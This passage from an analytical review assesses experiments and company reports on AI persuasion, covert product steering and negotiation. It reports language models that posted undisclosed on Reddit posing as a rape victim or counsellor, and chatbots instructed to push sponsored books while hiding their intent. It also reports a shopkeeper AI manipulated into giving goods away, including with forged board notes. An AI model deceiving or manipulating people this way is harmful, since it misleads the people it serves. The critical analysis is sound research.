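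The debt collection experiment can't separate the effect of a machine asking for payment from the effect of how well it conversed, because the caller's identity and behaviour changed together. If borrowers cared less about paying because a machine was asking, better conversation would solve only part of the problem. In the earlier Chinese sales calls, an undisclosed chatbot sold as many loan renewals as proficient workers did, but those customers were being offered loans rather than asked to repay them.

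Borrowers whom the AI called first were also more likely to miss later payments. Of these borrowers, 62.7% missed the next one, compared with 60.4% of those called only by people, and a gap of 1.3 percentage points remained at the twelfth payment. Choi and colleagues interpret this as lasting alienation from the company. Another possible explanation is that many borrowers learned that being late had few immediate consequences, because the company kept them in the same group when they fell behind again and the AI called them repeatedly.

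Choi and colleagues tested whether any weak first call causes lasting damage by looking at first calls made at weekends and first calls made by inexperienced staff. Weekend calls recovered 1.5 points less on day 2 and calls by inexperienced staff 1.1 points less, but both differences disappeared within days. The AI's initial deficit was much larger, at 8.8 points, so, as they acknowledge, these results don't show that an equally ineffective person would have done less lasting harm.

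The AI could still make financial sense for small debts. Net of callers' salaries, its disadvantage near the 300-yuan limit was no longer statistically significant after about eight months. For larger debts, weighted by the amount owed, it remained slightly behind after a year. These calculations leave out the costs of recruiting and training callers and of developing the software.

### Shopping assistants that favour some products

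A shopper who asks a chatbot for advice may not know that it is trying to sell a particular product. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had 528 people in Britain ask GPT-4 about two Haruki Murakami novels for up to ten minutes. The researchers instructed the model to favour one novel, chosen at random, without lying. Participants knew that the model represented a hypothetical seller who preferred to sell some books over others, but they didn't know which ones. They then chose the book they would want to buy, without actually buying it.

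Werner and colleagues estimate that 36% of participants would have chosen differently if the chatbot had favoured the other book. The 36% is the difference between steering people towards a book and steering them away from it. If steering was equally strong in both directions, a biased chatbot would raise a book's share by about 18 percentage points compared with a neutral one, but the experiment had no neutral chatbot to test this.

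When asked afterwards, 39% of participants did not report that the chatbot had tried to influence them. Among those who did, 96% correctly named the book it favoured. Guessing would have been right only half the time, so most of them had probably noticed something, though the question may have made them think about it for the first time. The steering also worked on participants who noticed it.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, made the choice more realistic. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose a book from 5,495 real Kindle titles, and told them they would receive the one they chose. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the titles as sponsored. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

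| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

A fifth of the books were sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. People chose sponsored books about as often with a chatbot as with a search page, unless the chatbot was instructed to persuade them. The results don't show how a human bookseller with the same instructions would have done.

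Participants who noticed bias named the books they thought the chatbot had promoted, and their detection score is the share of those books that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22.3% of people with the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books it had promoted. The score is harder to interpret when the books had labels, because a participant might see the word "Sponsored" and still not consider the chatbot biased. A score of 35.1% therefore doesn't mean that most people missed the labels.

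The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. A rough 95% interval runs from a reduction of about 13 points to an increase of 1 point, so disclosure could have had a useful effect or none. The two groups also took part in separate studies about two weeks apart, which makes the comparison less reliable. The warning said that the chatbot would promote some products, but not how. In the British policy experiment described earlier, quoting the chatbot's instructions cut persuasion by about half, so more specific warnings might work better in shops too.

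The persuasive chatbots rarely invented facts. On average, they wrote 67 more words about each sponsored book than about the alternatives, and they often added caveats to the other books. Participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot did more to play down the alternatives. The models chose these tactics themselves, so the correlation doesn't prove that the caveats caused the choices. Checking a shopping assistant's statements for errors could miss much of its bias, because an accurate description can still leave out a competing product's strengths.

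### Choosing a product and paying for it

After choosing, participants could exchange their book for one dollar. Only 30% to 39% of each group kept the book, although titles in the catalogue cost an average of 7.40 dollars. Salvi and colleagues argue that persuasion produced real conviction, because people kept their books about as often whether or not a chatbot had persuaded them. However, most participants in every group took the dollar. With about 400 people per group, the margin of error for a difference between two groups is nearly 7 percentage points, so the study could have missed a moderate drop in the share who kept their books.

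The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let participants decide again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one-seventh, in the three persuasion groups and by 1.2 points in the search group. Even participants who had seen the warning and labels reacted to the revelation, perhaps because they learned more from it about the chatbot's purpose.

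Hackenburg and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that AI can persuade people to make purchases, which goes beyond what it measured. Persuasion changed which book people selected when selection was free, but it didn't increase the share who kept a book, and nobody spent their own money. The researchers later paid participants the price of the e-book because they couldn't deliver the books, but this problem arose after data collection, so it couldn't have affected anyone's choice. A seller would still benefit if a chatbot redirected customers who had already decided to buy. The experiment doesn't show how many people would buy something they otherwise wouldn't have, or how many would return it a week later.

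### Accepting an AI interviewer

In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters evaluated all the interviews and decided whom to hire. The jobs were entry-level customer service positions in the Philippines (ERE, *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study*, 2025). Unlike the AI debt collector, the voice agent used a language model, according to the researchers' preregistration, *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI* (2025).

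Nearly four in five applicants given a choice picked the AI interviewer, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Applicants in all three groups accepted job offers at similar rates and rated the interviews similarly, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). The AI therefore didn't drive many candidates away, even though they rated it less natural and technical problems disrupted about 7% of its interviews.

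The AI asked questions to help recruiters assess candidates, but it didn't bargain over pay or decide whom to hire, so the interviews were not negotiations. Applicants may also have chosen the AI because they could get an earlier appointment. Someone who is happy to describe their work experience to a machine may still want to ask a person for a higher salary, because a person might make an exception.

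Jabarian and Henkel also found that applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer, and the share of applicants still employed after 30 days was 17% higher. These results concern how well the interviews helped people select staff, and they don't show whether applicants would get better or worse terms from an AI negotiator.

### Covert comments on Reddit

On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, members post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 comments there that were written by language models. They did not tell the members or moderators, so users had no choice about taking part, unlike the applicants who could choose their interviewer and knew that one option was an AI. The moderators revealed the experiment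 in April 2025.

The researchers tested three versions of the AI. The first received only the post, the second also received personal details that a language model had inferred from the author's posting history, and the third was trained to imitate successful comments on the forum. In an unpublished draft, they reported that about 17% of the first version's comments earned deltas, compared with about 18% for the second, 9% for the third and 3% for human comments.

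The comparison with people is the weakest part of the study. The researchers could randomly assign posts to different versions of the AI, but human members chose when and where to comment. A member might write two sentences under a post whose author had stopped reading. A fair comparison would use human replies written under the same posts, at similar times and with similar effort. Deltas are also an imperfect measure of opinion, because some people may award one for a minor point or out of courtesy. Nobody measured whether those who gave a delta still held their new view weeks later.

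In some comments, the AI also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. These invented identities and experiences may have swayed readers, so the result doesn't show how persuasive the same model would have been without them.

The moderators objected that members had not consented and that the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. They also complained that the researchers had begun using personalised arguments without consulting the university's ethics commission. The researchers argued that the subject was important enough to justify the deception and that disclosure would have made a realistic test impossible. They said they had checked each comment for harmful content before posting it. The university issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish the study.

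The realistic setting makes the experiment valuable, because members were reading and arguing for their own reasons. Researchers could get consent without full disclosure by asking a forum's members in advance whether they would accept some unlabelled AI comments during a stated period. This would make members more suspicious, so the experiment would measure persuasion among people on their guard.

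The Zurich draft's figures deserve little weight because other researchers can't properly check them. The draft never passed peer review, and its claim that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as people depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the 3% human figure. Publication doesn't guarantee accuracy, but it makes errors easier to find, and a mistake in the Zurich data may never be discovered. The debates with GPT-4 and the conspiracy experiments both needed corrections after publication, and readers can see what changed.

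### Bargaining in a second-hand market

None of these field experiments measured haggling over a price. A trial on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for used goods, could help to fill that gap. Deng (2026), in *AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, planned for 100 participants to contact the sellers of 2,000 real listings, with 500 contacts in each of four conditions:

| Condition | Help from AI |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
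| 2 | Information |
| 3 | Information and messages that the buyer can't edit |
| 4 | Information and messages that the buyer can edit |

For each type of product, a participant selects four listings, and a computer assigns one to each condition. Each participant therefore bargains both with and without AI, so differences in skill between buyers don't distort the comparison. The sellers are real people with goods to sell, and the experiment gives them no AI help.

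Most of these conditions test AI as an adviser. The third comes closest to testing AI as a counterpart, because a human buyer passes the AI's own words to the seller. Comparing it with the second would show whether AI-written messages get a better price than a buyer with the same information, and comparing it with the fourth would show whether human editing helps.

The main outcomes are whether the seller offers any price concession and the size of the discount:

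(posted price − negotiated price) / posted price.

If a seller lists a camera at 1,000 yuan and agrees to 850, the discount is 15%, but the researchers can't tell who got more of the surplus because they don't know the lowest price the seller would have accepted. Buyers and sellers can also agree on a price without completing the sale, so the main outcomes can't show whether a tough AI gets larger discounts but loses more purchases.

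The registry entry, last updated on 4 February 2026, lists the trial as ongoing and contains no results. The bargaining was due to run until the end of April. Deng registered the trial on 1 February, about a month after the bargaining was due to begin. The registration therefore protects less against choosing outcomes to suit early results than one filed before the first message to a seller.

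## Reports from organisations that already use AI negotiators

Some companies that let software negotiate with suppliers or customers report how much money it saves. Their reports cover real contracts, unlike most of the experiments. But they rarely include a proper comparison group, so a large average saving doesn't show that an AI negotiates better than a person would.

### How choosing the contracts can create a saving

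Suppose a retailer has 1,000 supply contracts. In 200 of them the price is out of date, and any competent negotiator could cut it by 10%. In the other 800, nobody could cut it by more than 2%. The managers give the 200 contracts with outdated prices to a chatbot and leave the rest to their staff.

| Negotiator | Contracts | Average saving |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 200 with outdated prices | 10% |
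| Staff | 800 with current prices | 2% |
| Either, with a random mix of contracts | 20% outdated, 80% current | 3.6% |

The chatbot seems to save five times as much as the staff, although both are equally good. The average can also leave out suppliers who refuse. If only half of the 200 suppliers sign a new contract, the chatbot saves 10% per completed deal but 5% across all the suppliers it approached.

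Companies choose which contracts their AI negotiators handle. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, Remko Van Hoek and Mary Lacity describe how managers and buyers at Maersk, the Danish shipping company, picked the deals that best suited automated negotiation. Walmart's buyers have to consider automation but can opt out if they document their reasons. Pactum, which sells negotiation software to Walmart and others, asks potential customers in its *Capture savings* which suppliers are "leaving value behind", and suggests a pilot of around 150 negotiations. A company that picks those suppliers for the pilot will probably save more than it would on its other contracts.

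The software provider may also benefit from a high savings figure. Van Hoek and Lacity mention one that takes its fees out of the savings, which gives it a reason to start with easy contracts and count the savings generously.

### Walmart's supplier chatbot

Walmart uses a chatbot to renegotiate contracts with suppliers. It has thousands of small contracts that its buyers have no time to revisit, according to Retail Dive. It started with small suppliers in one country, then extended the chatbot to medium-sized suppliers and other countries. Van Hoek and Lacity report average savings of 7% to 10%. In return, suppliers got better termination terms, earlier payment or a chance to sell more to Walmart.

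Large companies usually offer small suppliers standard terms that the suppliers can't change, so many of these suppliers would otherwise not have negotiated at all. The chatbot may therefore have saved Walmart a lot compared with leaving the contracts alone, but a human buyer with enough time might have saved more. The average also doesn't show how many of the suppliers Walmart approached agreed to a deal.

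A saving also doesn't measure a company's share of the surplus. Suppose a supplier cuts its price by 8% in return for payment 60 days earlier. If the retailer borrows at 6% a year, paying early costs it about 1% of the price (6% × 60/365), so it gains 7%. If the small supplier borrows at 20%, early payment is worth 3.3% to it, so it loses only 4.7%. Together they gain 2.3%, which a reported saving of 8% doesn't show.

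Some of the larger figures for automated negotiation cover electronic auctions, in which suppliers bid against each other, as well as chatbots. Walmart International automated negotiations for over $7 billion of spending and gained at least 5% more value than with traditional methods, while Maersk saved 7% to 8% on $1 billion a year. Up to 150 suppliers took part in a single Walmart auction, so competition could explain much of the saving.

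Of the suppliers, 67% found the chatbot easy to use and 83% liked being able to make a counteroffer. These answers don't support the title of Griffin (2023), *Walmart’s suppliers would rather negotiate with AI than a human*, because neither compares the chatbot with a person. A supplier who had never been able to negotiate with Walmart might welcome any opportunity to do so. A teaching case from the Thunderbird School of Global Management describes how companies had difficulty maintaining supplier relationships after introducing Pactum's software. This fits the laboratory experiments of Herold and colleagues, in which suppliers were less eager to deal again with a competitive chatbot.

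### Fixed rules and language models

The procurement chatbots work differently from GPT-5 in the property sale. Van Hoek and Lacity call the chatbots' outcomes "deterministic", meaning the same inputs produce the same result. Managers decide in advance which trade-offs they will accept, such as a discount for faster payment, and the chatbot presents these options to the supplier. According to Human Progress' *Contract negotiation bots could soon be on both sides of the table*, Pactum can use language models to analyse purchase requests, but the models don't generate new clauses. Pactum says it refers any terms outside a customer's limits to the customer's staff.

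Companies also differ in how much they let the software decide. A person at Maersk approves the final agreement, while Walmart lets AI agree restocking terms for some frequently bought, low-margin items without human approval, according to the MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics' *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*. The savings are therefore better evidence of the value of applying sensible rules to many neglected contracts than of a language model's ability to persuade. A supplier can't persuade such a system to exceed its limits, but it also can't propose a trade that nobody thought of beforehand.

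### Haggling with shoppers and second-hand buyers

Companies such as Nibble sell online shops chatbots that haggle with customers. A shop can't measure the benefit by comparing customers who haggle with those who don't, because people who start to haggle probably already want the product, and some would have paid full price. Suppose an item costs a shop 70 and sells for 100, and 50 out of 1,000 visitors buy it. With a haggling bot, 60 buy it at an average price of 92. The number of sales rises by 20%, but profit falls from 1,500 to 1,320. The shop could measure the bot's effect on profit by offering it to a random half of its visitors.

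On Xianyu, the Chinese second-hand marketplace from the previous section, an AI can bargain for the seller. Kong, Han and colleagues (2025), in *FishBargain*, combined a language model with separate rules for prices:

1. The software works out what the buyer is offering, including indirect offers such as "How about a 20% discount?"
2. A language model chooses one of seven actions, such as rejecting or countering the offer, after considering what the buyer might do next.
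3. The system randomly picks a way of talking, such as stressing the item's quality or warning that it may sell soon.
4. If the reply needs a price, the system draws one at random between limits that depend on the buyer's offer and the seller's minimum.
5. A language model writes the message.

Kong and colleagues, who work for Alibaba, compared the full system with a plain language model and with versions that had only one of the additions. They measured the price in each deal as

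(deal price − seller's minimum) / (list price − seller's minimum).

| Version | Negotiations that ended in a deal | Price measure |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 55.3% | 0.048 |
| With price tracking | 68.2% | 0.149 |
| With the seven actions | 56.1% | 0.113 |
| With ways of talking | 59.6% | 0.096 |
| With anticipation of the buyer | 60.8% | 0.117 |
| Full system | 69.3% | 0.154 |

If a seller lists a camera at 1,000 yuan and would accept 800, these averages correspond to about 810 yuan with the plain model and 831 with the full system. (The paper says that a higher value favours the buyer, but the formula implies the opposite.) Price tracking alone produced almost all of the improvement in both columns. The plain model's main weakness was apparently in keeping track of numbers rather than in choosing arguments. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Bargain Skills in LLM-Based Seller Agents* (Wang,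 Chong and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a benchmark of 3,014 tasks that tests whether AI sellers keep track of what buyers want.

Thousands of sellers have tried FishBargain, but the table compares versions of the software with each other, not with human sellers. GPT-4o judged whether the two sides had agreed and at what price, so a "deal" here may not be a completed sale. Individual sellers are often offline when a buyer writes, and an AI that replies immediately could help them even if it bargains no better than they do.

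### A shopkeeper that gave things away

In 2025, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, and the shop lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the model chose the stock, set prices and wrote to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Employees talked it into providing discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted and giving away some items, including a tungsten cube. After one employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when 99% of customers were staff, the model announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it offered them again within days.

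Anthropic then used newer models, gave Claudius better tools and added a second AI as its chief executive. According to the follow-up report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved after the AI executive was introduced. But refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and the executive approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. Anthropic credits the executive less than the procedures that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering. Employees had also begun to tire of asking for deals, which may explain some of the drop in discounts.

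Outsiders still found the shop easy to exploit. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), nearly 70 journalists took part when Anthropic moved the experiment to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. They twice persuaded Claudius to cut all its prices to zero, once by appealing to its "communist roots" and once with forged notes from a board meeting. Claudius ended up more than 1,000 dollars in the red.

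In *PieArena*, by contrast, GPT-5 took 60% of the surplus from business students. GPT-5 may simply be a better negotiator, but it also had an easier task. It had private instructions with a clear alternative to a deal, one opponent at a time and at most six rounds. Claudius had to work out its own limits and deal with many people who could keep trying. If each of 70 people has an independent 2% chance of getting every price cut to zero, the chance that at least one succeeds is

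1 − 0.98⁷⁰ ≈ 76%.

Anthropic's staff and the journalists were trying to trick the shop, which most ordinary customers wouldn't do. But in a real shop with thousands of customers, only a few would have to try, because one successful trick is enough for everyone to get free goods. Anthropic suspects that Claudius behaved like a friend who wants to be nice because models are trained to be helpful. A company's fixed price limits would partly restrain this tendency.

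### When agents bargain for both sides

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested a marketplace in which AI agents did all the bargaining. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. An AI agent for each employee then negotiated on Slack, with 100 dollars to spend and no further contact with the employee. The agents made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars, and the employees later exchanged the goods.

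Anthropic ran four versions of the market, three of them simulated. In two of the four, each participant had an equal chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants didn't know about this difference. Because the models were assigned at random, comparing them provides stronger evidence than a company's average saving.

| Outcome | Difference with Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
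|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price of the same item when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

These price differences are large, given that the median item cost 12 dollars. In the most striking case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for 65 dollars, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for 38. However, the agents chose their own deals, so Opus may have been better at finding keen buyers as well as at bargaining with them. Liang and Xu, and Zhu and colleagues, also found large differences between models.

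Anthropic says that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 to 7, where 4 was balanced and each end meant the deal was unfair to one side. Haiku's deals averaged 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. These averages may hide some complaints if the ends of the scale stand for the buyer and the seller. A good agent would then push the rating one way when it buys and the other way when it sells, so the average could stay near 4 even if people noticed the unfairness in both cases.

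The other evidence is also inconclusive. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 (61%) preferred their results with Opus. The rough 95% interval is 42% to 76%, so people may have had no preference or a fairly strong one. The experiment shows that a clear price difference need not produce an obvious difference in satisfaction. It did not test how well people haggle with an AI, because the agents bargained with each other and people saw only the results.

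In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on its chance of selling or on prices, once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. But in Herold's experiments, a competitive chatbot got better terms from people. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because participants in Project Deal chose their own instructions and the agents on both sides were versions of Claude.

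### Trading books

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a second market that tested instructions more directly. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their reading tastes, and let an agent trade for them. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* reports that 201 people took part. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half also had to help everyone leave with a book.

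Anthropic then reran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions. Ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher than cooperative ones, while using Opus instead of Haiku added 0.12. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* gives the scale as 0 to 1.

According to Clubic, that score depends on Claude's ranking of the books, not the participant's. The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of the 45 possible pairs of ten books, when guessing would have got 22 or 23 right. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat. But if an agent swaps a book for one it ranks higher, and the pair is typical, there is a 39% chance that its owner preferred the first book. A stronger model can therefore be better at getting a book that its owner doesn't want. Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly because agents lacked information about people, and its researchers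 suggest testing whether an agent has understood its client, according to Realtid.

### Who supplied the evidence

| Claim | Main source of the evidence | Closest independent test |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot saves Walmart 7% to 10% | Academics' study of participating companies | Herold and colleagues compared two chatbot styles, without a human buyer |
| FishBargain helps sellers make more deals | Alibaba | Deng's trial on Xianyu studies AI help for buyers instead |
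| A stronger agent gets better prices | Anthropic | Other researchers found similar gaps between models |
| Customers can talk an AI shopkeeper into giving goods away | Anthropic | Journalists did it in their own newsroom |

Van Hoek and Lacity don't sell negotiation software, but any saving still depends on an estimate of what a company would otherwise have paid. Pactum's promise of control and Alibaba's claim about more deals have less outside support. Anthropic sells access to both Opus and Haiku, so it has a commercial interest in finding that the stronger model is worth paying for, but not in showing that its AI shopkeeper gave away a tungsten cube.

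## How far the laboratory results carry over to shops and workplaces

Unlike most participants in the experiments, a customer can ignore a chatbot, buy elsewhere or ask another AI for advice. Some of these differences should make an AI less effective outside the laboratory and others should make it more effective, so reducing every result by the same amount would not be accurate.

### Paying people to pay attention

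Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, measured how hard it is to get people to talk with an AI and how persuasive it is once they do. In their first experiment, with 5,198 people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Other participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, or an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later. In a second experiment, campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds were at least as persuasive as a newer version of Claude.

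Chen and colleagues then bought advertisements on Meta that invited people to chat with the AI. Even with an offer of one dollar for a conversation, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. In the survey experiments, at least half of the people assigned to the chatbot wrote four messages.

Video advertisements reach people who haven't volunteered to watch, but those people can look away. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect in the survey would remain if it ran as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. Their median guess was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. These are opinions about videos, so they don't show how much of a chatbot's effect would remain.

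The guesses matter for the claim that AI persuades more cheaply than a traditional campaign, at $48 to $74 per voter instead of $100. That comparison assumes that the chatbot keeps all of its effect outside the survey and the advertisement keeps only 1%. An advertisement costs about 5 cents per view and has a lasting effect of 5 points in the survey. If a share *k* of that effect survives, the cost per persuaded voter is

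0.05 / (0.05 × *k*) = 1/*k* dollars.

This gives $100 if *k* is 1%, but only about $7 if *k* is 14%, the experts' median guess. AI would then be by far the more expensive method, even if its own effect carried over in full.

### From one conversation to a whole population

The average effect on everyone a campaign or company hopes to influence is

share reached × share of those who engage × immediate effect × share retained.

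The table applies this to a hypothetical campaign that wants to raise support for a policy in a city and a hypothetical shop that wants visitors to choose its sponsored products. The shares reached and engaged are invented, as is the shop's retained share, meaning the share of customers who don't reverse their choice. The campaign's effect and retained share come from Chen and colleagues. The shop's effect comes from the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, and is the difference between the persuading chatbot and the one that only listed sponsored books first.

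| | Campaign | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Share reached | 50% | 100% |
| Share of those who engage | 1% | 20% |
| Immediate effect on those who engage | 13 points | 34 points |
| Share retained | 38% | 85% |
| Average effect on everyone | 0.02 points | 5.8 points |

In a city of a million voters, the campaign would hold 5,000 conversations and gain about 250 lasting supporters. The shop's average effect is more than 200 times as large, and the biggest reason is that far more people engage. Shoppers have already come to choose a product, while a campaign has to interrupt people who are doing something else.

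The calculation assumes that people who engage respond like the participants in the experiments, though they may be more or less persuadable. Someone who opens a shop's chatbot wants advice and may be more receptive than a person who is paid to chat. But Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that people recruited through Meta seemed less persuadable, or less willing to engage, than those in the surveys. Experiments that require some conversation can't show how people respond when they are free not to engage.

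The published effects used in such a calculation may also be too large. DellaVigna and Linos, in *RCTs to scale*, compared academic trials of nudges, which are small changes in how people are offered a choice, with trials run by two large American "nudge units". Nudges raised the share of people who took the desired action by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the academic papers and 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials, which covered 23 million people.

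DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges, so the gap does not by itself show that most of the effect disappears at scale. If they are right, correcting for selective publication alone would reduce the academic average to roughly 3.6 points. For AI experiments, this is a reason to distrust small studies with striking results more than large preregistered ones, rather than to divide every result by six.

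### Most people's first decision is whether to haggle

Negotiation experiments leave out customers' choice of whether to bargain at all. *Beyond Propensity* (Hunsaker, Zhang and Lee, 2025) examined this choice in five studies with 5,881 Americans. Its best-known result is that 95% of people "choose not to negotiate up to 51% of the time". The figure comes only from the first study, which asked people how often they passed up opportunities to negotiate. On average they said about half of the time, according to Nautilus' *Americans Don’t Seem to Enjoy Negotiating* (2025), so the result does not mean that 95% of people refuse to negotiate.

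In the second study, participants imagined buying electronics priced from $20 to $20,000 and typically said they would need a saving of 21% to 36% to make negotiating worthwhile. In the third study, 49.7% said they would pay something to avoid negotiating. The average amount for a $20,000 car was $1,116.70, or about 6% of the price, according to Moneywise's *Car buyers pay an average $1,100 extra just to avoid haggling*. For a $2,000 car it was about $230, or about 12%.

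These answers seem inconsistent. Someone who would pay about $1,100 to avoid haggling over a $20,000 purchase should be willing to haggle for a $1,500 discount, rather than requiring 21%, or $4,200. People may doubt they would get the discount. If they think the chance is 27%, a $4,200 saving is worth about $1,100 on average. They may also think in percentages, as Hunsaker and colleagues suggest. The online survey measured intentions, and people may act differently in front of a dealer.

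The shop can also influence whether people negotiate. In six studies by Lee and Loschelder, people were less likely to start negotiating over a precise price than a round one, because a precise price made the other side seem inflexible. Data on 11,203 property listings showed the same pattern. An AI that sets a price of $1,237 instead of $1,250 might therefore discourage haggling through the price alone, although these studies didn't test an AI.

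Much of the harm or benefit to consumers may arise before anyone haggles. Suppose 100 people buy a washing machine and 20 of them haggle. If an AI gets 10 dollars more from each haggler than a human salesperson would, customers lose 200 dollars. If the shop also raises its posted price by 5 dollars, the 80 who don't haggle together lose 400 dollars. An experiment that measures only how the surplus is split wouldn't measure that larger loss.

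But AI could also help people who dislike confrontation. According to Nautilus, the studies suggest that people avoid haggling because they fear conflict and social stigma, and typing to a machine may feel less awkward than challenging a salesperson. If another 20 customers haggled and saved 50 dollars each, they would gain 1,000 dollars in total. Telling people that 80% of Americans haggle on Craigslist, a classified ads website, moderately increased their stated willingness to do so, but asking them to consider their hourly wage had no effect. A shop could test whether AI helps by randomly offering visitors a human or a chatbot and counting how many ask for a lower price.

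### What people stand to lose

Higher stakes should make people more careful, which would shrink an AI's influence, but there is little direct evidence of this. The book experiment by Salvi and colleagues let participants take one dollar instead of their chosen book. A pilot offered two dollars, and almost everybody took the money. Giving up two dollars for a book is much like paying two dollars for it, so a chatbot that strongly affects which book people pick may still sell very few books. However, people who take paid surveys probably value a cash bonus more than most shoppers would.

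Changes in opinion are a poor guide to changes in behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. But across the models and strategies tested, the size of the effect on opinions was uncorrelated with the size of the effect on behaviour. The chatbot that changes customers' opinions most may therefore not be the one that sells most. Signing a petition is also free, so even this result is weak evidence about expensive purchases.

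People with a lot at stake often know more about the subject. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less. A supplier who knows what its materials cost may be harder to sway than a member of the public discussing pensions. But knowledge wasn't randomly assigned, and 5.4 points is still a large lead.

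### Somewhere else to go

A good alternative can protect a customer better than bargaining skill. Take the piano sale again, with a floor of 400, a ceiling of 500 and an AI as the seller. If the AI takes 60% of the surplus, the price is 460. A buyer skilled enough to get half pays 450. A buyer who finds an equivalent piano for 430 has a new ceiling, and the AI's 60% share now gives a price of

400 + 0.6 × (430 − 400) = 418.

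Bargaining as well as the AI saves the buyer 10, while finding the cheaper piano saves 42 with no improvement in skill.

Experimenters usually fix each side's alternatives to a deal in advance. Students selling the property to GPT-5 couldn't pause to look for another buyer, so the experiment may overstate what an AI would gain from people who can. It may understate the gain from people with fewer options than the students had, such as a tenant or a borrower in arrears, who may have nobody else to turn to. The share each side gets in a laboratory negotiation is therefore hard to apply elsewhere unless we know what each side could do if it walked away.

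### Time to think and a second opinion

A shopper who can close the chat and come back tomorrow has more time to find weak points in an argument. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, fast messages may have given people less chance to think of counterarguments. The AI lost its lead over the debaters when its messages were slower and shorter, but because both changed together, the test can't show whether time to think made the difference. Opinions formed with little thought usually fade faster, but the AI's effect didn't fade faster than the human persuaders'. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because both effects had nearly disappeared after several months.

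Repeated dealings could weaken or strengthen an AI's influence. Claude's lead shrank during Liu's quiz, and Herold's suppliers were reluctant to deal again with a competitive chatbot, which suggests that tactics that work in one conversation may hurt a company later. But Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them. Someone who gets good advice from a shopping assistant for a year may stop checking it. None of the experiments lasted long enough to test this.

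Outside the laboratory, people can also consult an AI of their own. A customer at home can ask another chatbot in seconds whether a suspicious claim is true. The people being persuaded in Hackenburg's experiment couldn't easily do this because pasting was disabled. Salvi and colleagues cite an industry figure that about 23% of American consumers made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025.

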